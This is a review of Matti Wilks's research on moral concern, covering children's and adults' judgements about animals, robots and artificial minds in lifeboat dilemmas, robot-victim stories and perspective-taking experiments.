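# Matti Wilks's research on moral concern for animals and artificial beings

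## Matti Wilks and the study of the moral circle up to 2018

Matti Wilks is a developmental and social psychologist at the University of Edinburgh who studies which beings people think deserve moral concern and how that judgement changes between early childhood and adulthood. The beings studied include strangers, foreigners, dogs, pigs and, in more recent work, robots and AI systems. Psychologists frame these as questions about the moral circle, the boundary that a person or society draws around the beings it considers worthy of moral concern.

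In this research, moral concern means giving weight to a being's interests for its own sake. An owner who pays for an old cat's operation with nothing to gain shows moral concern for the cat, but a farmer who treats a sick cow only to protect the milk yield does not show moral concern for the cow. A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong, and a moral patient is a being that others can wrong. When a man kicks a dog, the man is the agent and the dog is the patient. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent.

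Sentience is the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. A dog that yelps when someone steps on its paw presumably has it. This is the narrower of two senses in *Foundations of Animal Sentience (ASENT)*, a research project at the London School of Economics. The broader sense is the capacity to feel anything at all. Speciesism is giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. Someone who wants an anaesthetic for a dog before surgery but not for a pig, and can offer no reason except that it is a pig, is speciesist in this sense.

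### Career, affiliations and ethical view

Wilks completed a PhD at the University of Queensland in 2018, held postdoctoral posts at Princeton (2018) and Yale (2019 to 2021), and then joined the University of Edinburgh. The university's undated staff profile, *Matti Wilks*, lists Wilks as a lecturer, but Knowing Animals' podcast page *Children's moral circles with Matti Wilks* (4 August 2025) lists Wilks as a reader. Reader is the more senior rank in British universities, so the most likely explanation is that Wilks has been promoted and the profile is out of date.

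Wilks's doctoral research focused on how children see in-groups and out-groups in response to immoral behaviour, rather than on animals, according to the University of Queensland student page *Matti Wilks*. By 2023–24 Wilks's work centred on the moral circle. In *Dr Matti Wilks*, a profile at IASH, Edinburgh's humanities institute, Wilks names a particular interest in "distant others", which include people far away in space, culture or time, animals, and artificial entities such as robots and AI systems.

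Wilks has held two outside positions that bear on how to read this research. One is on the advisory board of the Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit that studies moral circle expansion, the process by which societies come to grant moral concern to more kinds of beings. Wilks is listed as an advisory board member in the byline of *Extending Perspective Taking to Nonhuman Animals and Artificial Entities* (Ladak, Wilks and Anthis, 2023), a post of 20 November 2023 that announced a joint paper. The Institute began in 2017 with farmed animals and added artificial sentience in late 2020 (Ladak, 2021, *2021 End of Year Summary*). By January 2026 it focused on digital systems that appear to have minds (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*). The other position is trustee of the UK arm of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, according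 to the organisation's undated page *Matti Wilks*.

Both organisations want people to do more for distant others, and Wilks studies why people do or do not. This overlap is a reason to check the studies' designs and numbers before relying on anyone's summary, but it is not evidence that the findings are wrong. Wilks has pointed out that colleagues who study prejudice against humans never have to explain their motives, because everyone already accepts that topic.

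That remark comes from a January 2023 podcast interview, Sentience Institute's *Matti Wilks on human-animal interaction and moral circle expansion* (2023), in which Wilks also described a personal ethical view. Wilks argued that even if nothing "truly matters", bad experiences likely matter to the beings that have them, so reducing suffering is worth doing. When the host extended this to digital minds (possible artificial entities with their own experiences), Wilks agreed that "it doesn't really matter who's suffering".

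Wilks admitted to leaning slightly toward negative utilitarianism, which puts reducing suffering ahead of increasing happiness, but worried about the label because of its extreme implications (a world with nobody in it contains no suffering). Wilks preferred a sliding scale on which suffering outweighs wellbeing by more as it grows more severe. Wilks thought the evidence for simple suffering in animals was clearer than the evidence for any higher kind, and declined to make confident claims about whether or how digital minds can suffer.

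Wilks qualified all this by saying "My job isn't to figure out what is true", but to understand what other people think. This distinction is sound but easy to forget. Later in the same interview, Wilks suggested that the lesson of the research on speciesism is perhaps that "we should just be caring about animals a little bit more", without making them the equals of humans. Findings about what people judge cannot support that lesson without an ethical premise, such as Wilks's own premise about suffering. If six-year-olds value dogs highly, for example, they may have seen something that adults have trained themselves to ignore, or they may not yet understand what is at stake.

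### From Singer's circle to a scale

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the moral circle its modern form in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), although the historian W. E. H. Lecky had written about widening moral boundaries in 1869. In Singer's account, concern begins with kin and one's own group, as we would expect from biology, and widens as people look beyond their own narrow perspective and self-interest. Singer was describing historical change, but psychologists also needed a way to measure the moral circle because they wanted to know how individuals differ.

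Early measures gave participants a yes-or-no choice, asking them to circle the entities that belonged in their moral circle or cross out those that did not. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*, a review by Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), reports that people who decide whom to exclude end up with larger circles than people who decide whom to include. Presumably the doubtful cases stay where they started. Comparing animals with humans also produces more concern than comparing humans with animals. The measured size of someone's moral circle therefore depends partly on how the question is asked.

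In 2016 Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, in *Moral Expansiveness*, replaced the binary choice with four zones. On their Moral Expansiveness Scale a participant assigns each of 30 entities to one of these:

- the inner circle (3 points), for entities whose welfare the participant feels a moral obligation to ensure;
- the outer circle (2 points), for entities that deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of responsibility;
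- the fringes of moral concern (1 point), for entities that deserve minimal concern and create no obligation;
- outside the boundary (0 points), where concern would be "extreme or nonsensical".

The total runs from 0 to 90 and combines breadth (how many kinds of entity receive any concern) with depth (how much each receives). The entities fall into ten categories of three: family and friends, in-group, out-group, revered people, stigmatised people, villains, high-sentience animals, low-sentience animals, plants, and the environment. No category covers machines. Crimston and colleagues had also tried a category of objects, such as rocks, but dropped it because most respondents struggled to think about an object's moral standing.

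Adults' answers follow a fairly stable order. Family and friends come first, then other human groups, with the in-group ahead of the out-group. Highly sentient animals come next, followed by the environment, less sentient animals and plants. Adults often place villains outside the moral circle altogether. Individuals vary a good deal around this order. Across six studies, Crimston and colleagues found that people with higher total scores were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental causes before their own interests, to volunteer, and to say that they would give their lives for others, even after controlling for established measures such as empathy and moral identity.

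Wilks admires the scale but has raised two difficulties with it. First, people place both a chair and a white supremacist at the edge of the circle, the chair because morality doesn't apply to it and the white supremacist because of wrongdoing, so a low score can mean different things. Second, the total doesn't show how a person's concern is distributed. In the 2023 interview, Wilks cited work by Joshua Rottman and Crimston on people who care more about animals than about human out-groups. Such a person could have the same total as someone with the opposite priorities.

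### The 2018 study of children

Until 2018 nobody had traced when the adult order appears. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018) turned the scale into a game simple enough for a four-year-old. Wilks was the third of the five authors, followed by Jonathan Redshaw and Mark Nielsen.

They recruited 151 children aged 4 to 10 in the foyer of a large science museum, about twenty for each year of age. Each child sat beside a mat with three concentric circles and received 24 pictures, one at a time and in random order. There were two pictures for each of twelve categories, which included pets, food animals and objects. The experimenter asked how much the child cared about the person, animal or thing, and the child put the picture in the inner circle for a lot, the middle circle for a little, or the outer circle for not at all. After every six pictures,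 the experimenter checked that the child still remembered what the circles meant. At the end, each child earned six stickers and could give any number of them, unobserved, to children who might otherwise get none.

Children's moral concern already followed much of the adult ranking. At every age, children cared more about family than about other members of their in-group, more about the in-group than the out-group, and more about high-sentience animals such as dolphins than low-sentience ones such as beetles. They also ranked objects such as a shoe above villains such as a bully.

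Other preferences shifted with age. Older children cared more than younger ones about sick children, people in wheelchairs and trees, and less about cats and plates. The other 19 entities showed no reliable change. The gap between humans (excluding villains) and other living things grew. The odds of a more central place were about 1.2 times as high for humans as for other living things among younger children, and about 1.8 times as high among older children. The gap between pets and food animals shrank with age but remained large.

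The sticker results were weaker than the publicity suggested. In a University of Queensland press release of May 2018, *Caring for the sick and casting out villains*, the researchers said that children's preferences "predicted their real behaviour". Neldner and colleagues had expected children with wider circles overall to give more, but they found no significant relationship after allowing for age (r = .09, p = .29). Concern for humans did predict giving, but only just (r = .17, p = .04). It explained about 3 per cent of the variation and was the only significant result among six such tests. Concern for animals and other life did not predict giving, which is perhaps unsurprising because the stickers were going to other children.

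### Whether concern widened or narrowed with age

Later papers by some of the same researchers describe this study differently. In 2021 Wilks and co-authors cited it as showing that children's concern broadens with age. By 2025 the emphasis had moved to the animals that younger children placed at the centre. This reading fits the argument by Marshall, Wilks and colleagues in *When development constricts our moral circle* that, in several domains, young children start out with a wider moral circle than older children and adults.

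In their main analysis, Neldner and colleagues found no change in overall concern between the ages of 4 and 10 (p = .768), which supports neither description. The way children used the three circles did change. Younger children favoured the extremes and put more pictures in the outer circle, while older children made more use of the middle circle.

A hypothetical example shows why this is consistent with both accounts. Suppose a young child puts 12 pictures in the inner circle and 12 in the outer one, and an older child puts all 24 in the middle one. Their average concern is identical. The moral circle grows from 12 entities to 24 if it includes everything a child cares about at least a little, but shrinks from 12 to none if it includes only what a child cares about a lot.

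The evidence is stronger for the first reading than for the second. Neldner and colleagues tested the first and found that older children were clearly more likely to care at least a little about a given entity (p < .001), although they ran this test only after seeing the pattern in the data. They report no matching test for the inner circle. The claim about animals rests on the growing gap between humans and other life, and on the decline for cats, the only animal whose standing changed reliably by itself. Part of the growth in that gap must come from increased concern for sick and disabled people. The data therefore show that older children shut fewer things out completely and ranked humans further above the rest, but not that they lost concern for animals in general.

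It is also unclear what the game measured. Neldner and colleagues chose the word "care" because small children know it, but they concede that the younger ones may have sorted the pictures partly by familiarity or liking, so a four-year-old might put a cat in the inner circle out of fondness for cats. Neldner, Wilks and colleagues returned to this problem in a follow-up, *I May Not Like You, but I Still Care*, and concluded that children do distinguish moral concern from other constructs.

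The sample came from one museum, whose visitors are mostly white and middle-class, and Neldner and colleagues would not expect children in a hunter-gatherer society, for example, to develop in the same way. No adults played the game, so the comparison with adults rests on a different task with different instructions. From 2021, Wilks and others gave children and adults the same dilemmas about sinking boats with people and animals aboard.

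## How children and adults value animals and robots, 2021 to 2025

### Who gets saved from a sinking boat

In the 2018 circle game, a child could put every picture in the inner circle, so the game could not show how the child would choose between them. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks et al. (2021) asked participants to choose. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist then at Harvard, shared first authorship with Wilks, and the philosopher Guy Kahane and the psychologist Paul Bloom were co-authors. They told participants that two boats were sinking, that no one aboard could swim, and that there was time to save only one boat. Participants could also answer "can't decide".

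Each participant faced seven dilemmas with dogs and seven with pigs. In four of each seven, one boat held one person and the other held 1, 2, 10 or 100 animals. In the other three, one boat held one animal and the other held 2, 10 or 100 people. Wilks et al. chose pigs because they resemble dogs in size, behaviour and intelligence, but people eat them. Study 1 had 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 American adults. The children first practised with a choice between one bike and ten pens. They then had two checks, a choice between one person and ten plates and a choice between one person and ten worms, and Wilks et al. excluded children who failed both.

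The choices between one person and one animal came out as follows.

| Choice | Children, dog | Adults, dog | Children, pig | Adults, pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the person | 35% | 85% | 57% | 93% |
| Save the animal | 28% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Can't decide | 37% | 7% | 25% | 4% |

When choosing between a boat with one person and a boat with 100 dogs, 71% of children saved the dogs. The abstract says that "almost all adults" saved one human over even 100 dogs or pigs, but only 61% of adults chose the human over 100 dogs.

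Wilks et al. combined the seven dilemmas into one score by giving each a weight of log₂(2x), where x is the larger number of beings. Choosing to save one person over 1, 2, 10 and 100 animals therefore adds 1 + 2 + 4.32 + 7.64, which is about the stated maximum of 14.96. Saving one animal instead of one or more people subtracts the same amounts, and saving the larger group adds nothing. A participant who can't choose between one person and one dog, and otherwise saves the larger group, scores zero. Someone who thinks a person is worth five dogs would save the person over one or two dogs but not over ten, and would score 3. The logarithm keeps the largest dilemma from dominating the score, although saving one person over 100 animals still contributes about half of the maximum.

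Children averaged 0.24 for dogs, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 4.58 for pigs. Adults averaged 9.89 for dogs and 12.3 for pigs. Individual children's scores for dogs varied widely (the standard deviation was 6.66), and many children had a definite favourite one way or the other, so the average describes the group better than it describes any one child.

A child might save a dog out of fondness while knowing it is wrong. In Study 2, 61 children aged 7 to 9 and 64 adults therefore said which boat would be saved by "Mr. X", who always does the right thing. Children's scores rose slightly, to 1.74 for dogs and 5.15 for pigs, and adults' scores were 10.66 and 12.02. The gap between the age groups was about as large as before, so fondness alone can't explain it. Some children may have been guessing what adults consider right, but that would tend to make their answers more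 like the adults'.

Participants in Study 1 also rated the intelligence of people, dogs and pigs, and how much each can feel pain, sadness and fear. Children and adults gave similar ratings, so the adults' stronger preference for people doesn't come from a lower opinion of animal minds.

Contact with dogs was more strongly associated with children's choices. Children who were regularly around dogs leaned towards saving dogs (−2.26), while other children leaned towards saving people (2.40). Wilks et al. describe this as a strong impact of exposure, but the data are correlational, and families that keep dogs may differ in other ways. The difference was similar in size in the smaller Study 2 but not statistically significant.

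### Separating species from intelligence

Adults prefer people over animals more strongly than children do. This may be speciesism, or adults may give intelligence more moral weight than children do, even if both groups agree about how clever a pig is. Ordinary examples can't separate these explanations, because the people in them are nearly always smarter than the animals.

Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, avoided this problem by using a story. In the story, magical snow long ago made some people and some monkeys much smarter and others much less smart, and their descendants inherited the change. The smart people and smart monkeys are equally able to speak, solve hard puzzles and plan ahead. The less smart people and monkeys are also equal to each other, and can do none of these things. Everyone in the story feels pain and emotion to the same degree and can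 survive alone. Participants then chose between boats, scoring −1 for saving the person, 0 for "can't decide" and 1 for saving the monkey. The participants were 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. The children were 6 to 10 years old.

When a smart person was paired with an equally smart monkey, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14. In Spain, the averages were −0.60 and −0.18. The gap between the age groups was 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's d) in the United States and 0.55 in Spain. When the person and the monkey were both less smart, the gap was 0.84 in the United States and 0.43 in Spain.

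Calculating from the reported averages and standard deviations, about 64% of adults in Spain chose to save the smart person, 3% chose the equally smart monkey, and the rest couldn't decide. The same calculation suggests that about 53% of Spanish children chose the person and 35% chose the monkey. Children and adults differed more in how many would save the monkey than in how many would save the person.

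This is good evidence that the children gave less weight to species as such. Random answering is a poor alternative explanation, although it would also average zero and so look like an absence of speciesism. Caviola and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension question twice, and Spanish children reliably saved the smarter of two people or two monkeys. American children showed no such preference, but they favoured a "super smart" monkey, cleverer than any human, over a smart person (0.41), which random answers would not produce. It is still uncertain whether children value intelligence as much as adults do, because the American and Spanish results disagree.

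The Spanish participants also faced four dilemmas with one person against five monkeys, and the age difference was no longer significant (p-values ran from .07 to .42), though children still leaned further towards the monkeys in all four. Caviola and colleagues call the result difficult to interpret, but other answers in the study may help explain it. When the choice was between one smart person and five less smart people, adults clearly favoured saving the five, while children had no significant preference. Adults seem to care more about numbers. Going from one less smart monkey to five moved the adults' average by 0.56 towards the monkeys and the children's by only 0.23. If adults are both more attached to their own species and more attentive to numbers, these tendencies would push their answers in opposite directions when the choice is between one person and five monkeys.

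In these dilemmas, adults' preference for humans also looks less absolute than it did in the 2021 headline. Choosing between five smart monkeys and one smart person, Spanish adults leaned slightly towards the monkeys (0.16).

### Robots and the belief that they can feel

Robots allow a different test, because children and adults disagree about robots' mental lives. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) reports four experiments about a boy who pushes a victim called Drew to the ground or calls Drew a mean name. Drew was either another boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear.

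The first experiment had 116 children aged 4 to 13, each of whom heard about only one kind of Drew, and the second put the same questions to 156 American adults. Answers ran from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot). The average ratings of how much Drew was hurt, and of how far Drew could have experiences such as fear, hunger and happiness, were these:

| Victim | Hurt, children | Hurt, adults | Experience, children | Experience, adults |
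|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | 2.78 | 2.27 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Robot | 2.40 | 0.76 | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| Toy bear | 2.04 | 0.86 | 1.25 | 0.29 |

Adults grouped the robot with the toy. They thought it had a fair amount of agency, meaning abilities such as planning, memory and self-control (1.79, compared with 2.49 for the boy), but almost no feelings. Children rated the robot's agency about as high as the boy's.

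Reinecke and colleagues conclude that children thought the robot and the boy suffered to a similar degree, and more than the toy bear. But the robot's score for being hurt was almost exactly halfway between the other two, and the difference between robot and boy only just missed significance (p = .06). Children also said the bear was hurt quite a lot, so part of the robot's high score may reflect a general tendency to say yes. The bear stood out more clearly when children were asked about punishment. They wanted nearly as much punishment for hurting the robot (2.43) as the boy (2.58), and much less for hurting the bear (1.56).

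Because children might think a being can be hurt without thinking that this matters, the third experiment asked 148 children aged 5 to 10 whether it was okay to treat Drew this way. Each child now judged all three victims. The children found it somewhat more acceptable to mistreat the robot than the boy, and far more acceptable to mistreat the bear. The older they were, the more acceptable they found mistreating the robot and the less they believed it could feel. Believing that a victim has feelings predicted disapproval better than believing that it has agency.

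In the fourth experiment, 151 children could keep four tokens to exchange for a prize or give some away to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Older children gave less to the robot, relative to the boy, than younger children did (p < .047), but averaged over all ages, gifts to the boy and the robot did not differ significantly. Some children gave tokens to the rock, which suggests they were playing along, or being generous because an experimenter was watching. Reinecke and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Their samples came only from the United States and Canada. Their robot had a face and limbs, so the results may not apply to a chatbot.

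Older participants showed less moral concern for both robots and animals, but apparently for different reasons. Children and adults agreed about what dogs and pigs can feel but disagreed about whom to save. They also disagreed about what robots can feel, and their moral judgements about robots varied with that belief. A ten-year-old who doesn't mind when someone pushes over a robot may have the same values as a five-year-old but different beliefs about what robots can feel. The data are correlational, so a child could also decide first that robots don't matter and then deny that they have feelings. Still, someone who wanted to change people's minds about robots might have to argue about what robots can feel, whereas most adults already accept that pigs feel pain.

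### The case that growing up narrows concern

In 2025, the psychologist Julia Marshall, with Wilks, Caviola and Karri Neldner, drew on evidence about strangers as well as animals to argue that children's moral concern sometimes narrows with age. Some psychologists hold that it widens, much as Singer said people's concern had widened through history. Marshall and her colleagues define moral concern as a sense of obligation to help or protect others, and they look at what children judge, leaving aside what children do or feel.

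Besides animals, the research covers how people treat close relations compared with strangers, and people nearby compared with people far away. In one study led by Marshall, children aged 5 to 10 in five countries heard about a child who had fallen or was hungry while a parent, a friend or a stranger stood by. The youngest children in every country said that all three had to help. In Germany and the United States, older children said this only of parents. Older children in India and Japan generally said it of friends and strangers too, and those in Uganda were more likely than younger children to do so.

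To study the effect of physical distance, Marshall and Wilks told American adults and children aged 5 to 9 about a bystander who was near to or far from someone in need. Younger children were more likely than older children and adults to say that the bystander had to help, whatever the distance. The younger children pointed to how bad the situation was ("She might have broken her leg"). Older children more often said that people can choose for themselves.

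That last answer fits the argument poorly, because a child who thinks nobody has to help anybody has a weaker notion of duty, which is not the same as a smaller moral circle. The child may still believe a distant stranger's broken leg matters as much as a neighbour's. Neither set of stories directly tests whose interests children think count, since both are about who must act. The boat dilemmas come closer to testing that, so the evidence on animals is more important to the argument than its place as the third comparison suggests.

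Marshall and colleagues offer three explanations for the narrowing, which can operate together:

- Adults tell small children to be kind to everyone, and older children pick up more selective norms, such as individualism or the priority of humans.
- Older children grasp that time and money are limited, so that helping one person can mean not helping another.
- Experience fills out ideas such as friendship, distance and severity, so that older children see what sets a friend apart from a stranger and how hard it is to help someone on the other side of the world.

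The second explanation doesn't fit the boat scenarios well, because the experimenters explicitly told the children, including those who saved the dogs, that only one boat could be saved.

### Whether children learn speciesism from those around them

The first explanation is the oldest in Wilks's work. In 2021, Wilks et al. conceded that a mild preference for people might be unlearned, like a preference for one's own group, but argued that the much stronger adult preference is a "socially acquired ideology". City children in rich countries meet animals as pets and cartoon characters and know little about slaughterhouses or laboratories. As they learn how adults use animals, they come to believe that animals are there to be used.

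The age trend is the first difficulty. Wilks et al. had predicted that older children would favour people more, but they found no significant correlation with age for dogs (r = .12, p = .07) or pigs (r = .04, p = .59). Four years of school and family meals should teach a child something about how adults rank animals. Wilks et al. reply that the learning happens in adolescence. This is possible, but they tested no adolescents, and they drew the idea from this result, so the result can't also confirm it. The trend may not be flat either, since with 207 children the data are compatible with a true correlation of up to about .25 for dogs. Neldner and colleagues used the circle game again with 281 Australian children aged 4 to 10 and found changes with age.

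British evidence supports a later shift. McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022), in *The Development of Speciesism*, compared 119 children aged about 9 to 11 with 181 people aged 18 to 21 and 179 older adults. On a speciesism scale from 1 to 7, the children averaged 2.03, the young adults 2.56 and the older adults 2.42. When asked to sort a farm animal as food or pet, the children split almost evenly (56 to 53), while the older adults chose food by 132 to 32. Growing up in a different era is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the young adults were only about a decade older than the children. A lockdown prevented McGuire and colleagues from recruiting the adolescents they had planned to include.

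Faunalytics' *Adolescents Are More Speciesist Than Adults* summarises a study that did include adolescents, with mostly white British participants. If speciesism peaks in the teens and then falls, teenagers aren't just gradually absorbing adult opinion. The researchers suspect that learning about factory farming can make speciesism worse, because speciesism helps people cope with eating meat. A thesis, *Children's developing moral concern for animals*, found that only adults showed a motivated disregard for the intelligence of animals they regard as food. On this account, people are defending their existing habit of eating meat and don't need to be taught the conclusion. This account and the idea that teenagers absorb adult opinion make different predictions about a vegetarian teenager in a meat-eating town, who hears the same messages as everyone else but has no such habit to defend.

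Comparing cultures should provide the best test, because children who learn different norms should develop different views. The boat results come from the United States and Spain, and Caviola and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Poland, but all three are Western countries where most people eat meat. Wilks et al. expect adult-like views to appear sooner where children see animals killed for food, but their samples were mainly urban and white, so they can't tell whether this is true.

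*Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness* (2026) draws on a broader sample of 1,025 people aged 4 to 17 and 190 adults from 33 communities. Participants everywhere denied that animals have human-like thoughts, and this belief appeared early and stayed stable across the lifespan. Views about whether animals have human-like feelings varied more between cultures. The study concerns minds rather than moral worth, so it doesn't contradict the social-learning account. It suggests that children see humans as mentally special before they act on that belief in lifeboat dilemmas, and that they later give the belief a different weight.

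The Ugandan children came to believe that more people must help, which is a counterexample to the claim that growing up narrows concern. The result fits social learning, which predicts that different societies will influence children in different directions. Marshall and colleagues treat it as evidence of cultural influence and say only that concern narrows in some contexts. Because the study was about helping people, it does not show how Ugandan children's views of animals develop.

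Evidence about sharing is harder to fit with these findings. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that older children are more likely than younger ones to give stickers and other valued things to strangers, and to give up their own resources to correct an unfair division. They set this aside because they are studying judgements, and norms or the sacrifice involved can stop people from acting on what they believe. But having to sacrifice something is a reason for older children to give less, and in these studies they gave more. A five-year-old gives up nothing by saying that everybody must help, or by choosing to save a hypothetical dog. Other studies have found that children favour friends and family more as they get older, and Marshall and colleagues consider the behavioural evidence as a whole too unclear for firm conclusions.

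## From animals to artificial minds in 2023

By 2023 Wilks had published much more on animals than on machines, so any expectations about digital minds had to start from the animal research. In the January 2023 Sentience Institute interview, Wilks described a review, written with Karri Neldner, which found that children tend to value animals more if they think the animals are beautiful or good, or believe they have minds. Wilks expected the same qualities to matter for artificial entities, but was unsure about beauty, because a beautiful and very humanlike robot might unsettle people by seeming "too real".

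Wilks also expected positive contact to "go a long way" with artificial minds, once people can interact with them. Researchers have long studied such contact as a remedy for prejudice between human groups, and psychologists have more recently tried it with animals.

The first difference Wilks foresaw was substrate, the material in which a mind runs, such as brain tissue or silicon. If researchers showed that a dog was unusually intelligent, Wilks thought, people might readily give it more moral status, because it is made of the same stuff as we are. An equally intelligent AI system would face an extra barrier, which is higher because there is more room for doubt about a machine's mind than about a pig's. People who have just eaten meat, or expect to, are more likely to deny that animals have minds, and Wilks expected anyone with a motive for not caring about AI systems to seize on doubts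 in the same way.

The second difference was that robots could take up human social roles, whereas people rarely see animals, except perhaps their pets, as partners or rivals. Wilks cited one study in which the presence of robots brought different groups of people together, and another in which exposure to AI at work increased prejudice. Wilks proposed that the effect depends on where people draw the line between their own group and outsiders. Robots can unite humans by serving as a common out-group, or they can make other humans look like a threat. This explanation fits both results, but Wilks offered it after they were known, and a proper test would have to vary where people draw the line.

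Wilks and the psychologist Bastian Jaeger found that differences between entities explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in moral concern. Differences between the people judging them explained about another 30 per cent, and a further 30 per cent depended on the particular combination of person and entity.

### Naturalness, dilution and spillover

Wilks also studies why people prefer natural things. Children as young as five prefer an apple grown on a tree to one made in a laboratory. Adults prefer natural vitamin C to synthetic vitamin C even when researchers describe the two as identical, and one study found that they don't fully believe the description. The interviewer asked whether people would also see a digital copy of a human mind as inferior. Wilks thought they probably would, but noted that worries about naturalness mostly concern what goes into the body, such as food and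 medicine. An AI system stays outside the body, so people might object to it less than to replacing parts of someone's brain with computers. Wilks had no data on this. The vitamin result suggests a problem for experiments on digital minds, because participants may not believe researchers who tell them that a digital mind feels just what a human feels.

Some people worry that widening the moral circle weakens concern for those at its centre, but Wilks did not find this "particularly compelling". Wilks argued that few people would rate their family low just because they had come to care more about pigs, and that a small drop in concern for those at the centre need not be bad if nobody neglects their own child. Wilks cited no test of this judgement. Researchers could use the Moral Expansiveness Scale to test whether people who start to care about AI systems lower their ratings of friends and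 family. However, neither the scale nor the children's circle game measures whom people would help when they can't help everyone.

Wilks was cautiously optimistic that animal advocacy would also help artificial minds. People who care about one distant group usually care about others, so whatever increases concern for animals should often increase concern for artificial minds too. People who care more about animals than about human out-groups are an exception. However, Wilks knew of few methods that increased anyone's moral concern. The most promising was a compassion training programme tested by James Kirby, Wilks's former doctoral supervisor, which widened people's moral circles for at least a couple of weeks. Wilks called Kirby's study the first to show a real change rather than an effect of how the researchers framed the question.

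### Imagining the life of a pig or an emulation

Perspective-taking, deliberately imagining what another being thinks and feels, was another candidate. Experiments had found that it improves attitudes towards people of other races, old people and disabled people. In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) tested whether it also improves attitudes towards a farmed pig and an artificial mind. Ali Ladak was a researcher at the Sentience Institute and Jacy Reese Anthis its co-founder, so a positive result would have suited the organisation.

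In the first study, 271 American adults read an article about a pig that lived in a crowded indoor farm and was slaughtered. In the second, 273 read about a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical artificial mind made by scanning a human brain and running a software model of it. The emulation worked in a factory under unpleasant conditions, suffered psychologically, and was shut down when it became obsolete.

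Ladak and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. They asked one group to imagine how the pig or emulation felt, asked another to stay objective and detached, and gave the third no instructions. The third group provided a baseline, which most earlier experiments lacked. A 2020 meta-analysis by McAuliffe and colleagues found that, with human targets, the difference in empathy between the first two conditions came largely from the instruction to be objective, which reduced it. Ladak and colleagues expected perspective-taking to raise empathy more for pigs and emulations, since people don't readily empathise with them.

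Participants then rated their moral concern and two possible intermediate steps, empathic concern and self-other overlap, all from 1 to 7. Empathic concern is warm feeling for another being, measured here as the average of six ratings such as "compassionate" and "tender". Self-other overlap is how far people think of another being as part of themselves, measured by having them choose one of seven pictures of increasingly overlapping circles.

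The second study also introduced a Substratism Scale, which measures prejudice against a being because of the material its mind runs on. Ladak and colleagues took the six statements of an existing Speciesism Scale and replaced animals with artificial beings, as in "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7, and a higher average meant more substratism. Answers to the six statements were highly consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was .92 out of a maximum of 1).

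Consistency doesn't show that the scale measures prejudice. Someone who thinks no machine can feel anything would agree that artificial beings count for less, but could still give full moral weight to a machine that did feel. The Speciesism Scale has less of this problem, because most adults accept that pigs feel pain. Ladak and colleagues call for more work on the measure.

The average scores were as follows.

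| Measure (1 to 7) | Take its perspective | No instructions | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.72 | 4.93 |
| Speciesism | 2.98 | 3.27 | 2.86 |
| Empathic concern for the pig | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.03 |
| Self-other overlap with the pig | 3.86 | 3.35 | 2.93 |
| Moral concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Substratism | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Empathic concern for the emulation | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
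| Self-other overlap with the emulation | 3.13 | 3.05 | 2.62 |

The instructions had no significant overall effect on moral concern for pigs (p = .219) or emulations (p = .908), or on speciesism or substratism. Participants who took the emulation's perspective did report focusing more on its feelings (3.80 out of 5) than those with no instructions (3.40) or those trying to be objective (2.71). They also felt more empathic concern than the objective group, but did not show more moral concern for emulations.

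### How opposite effects can cancel out

Ladak and colleagues used mediation analysis to look for an explanation. This method divides an effect among the routes it might take. For example, an instruction might change empathic concern, which might then change moral concern. Empathic concern is called a mediator, and multiplying the strengths of the two links gives the indirect effect through it. The direct effect is the part that the mediators don't explain. The indirect and direct effects add up to the total effect.

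In the emulation study, people who stayed objective reported about half a point less empathic concern than people who took the emulation's perspective. Each extra point of empathic concern was associated with roughly half a point more moral concern, based on a result in an early version of the paper's *Supplemental Materials*, converted into points on the scale. Together, these figures suggest that staying objective reduced moral concern for emulations by about a quarter of a point through lower empathic concern.

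The paper reports these effects in standardised units, which allow comparisons between measures with different spreads. For staying objective compared with perspective-taking, they were:

- −0.07 through empathic concern;
- −0.05 through self-other overlap;
- +0.14 directly.

These add up to +0.02, and the paper's total is 0.03 because of rounding. On the seven-point scale, the two indirect effects together lowered moral concern by about half a point, and the direct effect raised it by slightly more. Statisticians call this competitive mediation. Ladak and colleagues found the same pattern for speciesism and for concern about farmed animals in general, but not for substratism.

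### Whether objectivity widens the circle

The positive direct effect led Ladak and colleagues to a new hypothesis. Most people have given little thought to what they owe pigs or emulations. Participants who stayed detached may have considered their values more carefully and concluded that neither species nor substrate matters morally. If so, encouraging objectivity could itself widen the moral circle.

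Some of Wilks's comments in the 2023 interview fit this idea. In then-unpublished work, people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge scored higher than others on traits such as open-minded thinking and had wider moral circles. Wilks suggested that some people come to care about distant others through strong feeling and others through reasoning. However, Wilks thought that appeals to reason had done little to improve attitudes to cultured meat.

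The experiments give the hypothesis only weak support, because nobody measured what participants were reasoning about. The direct effect is the part of the effect that the mediators don't account for, so its size depends on whether the mediators cause moral concern. Ladak and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, but they could not assign people's levels of empathy, and they warn against drawing confident causal conclusions.

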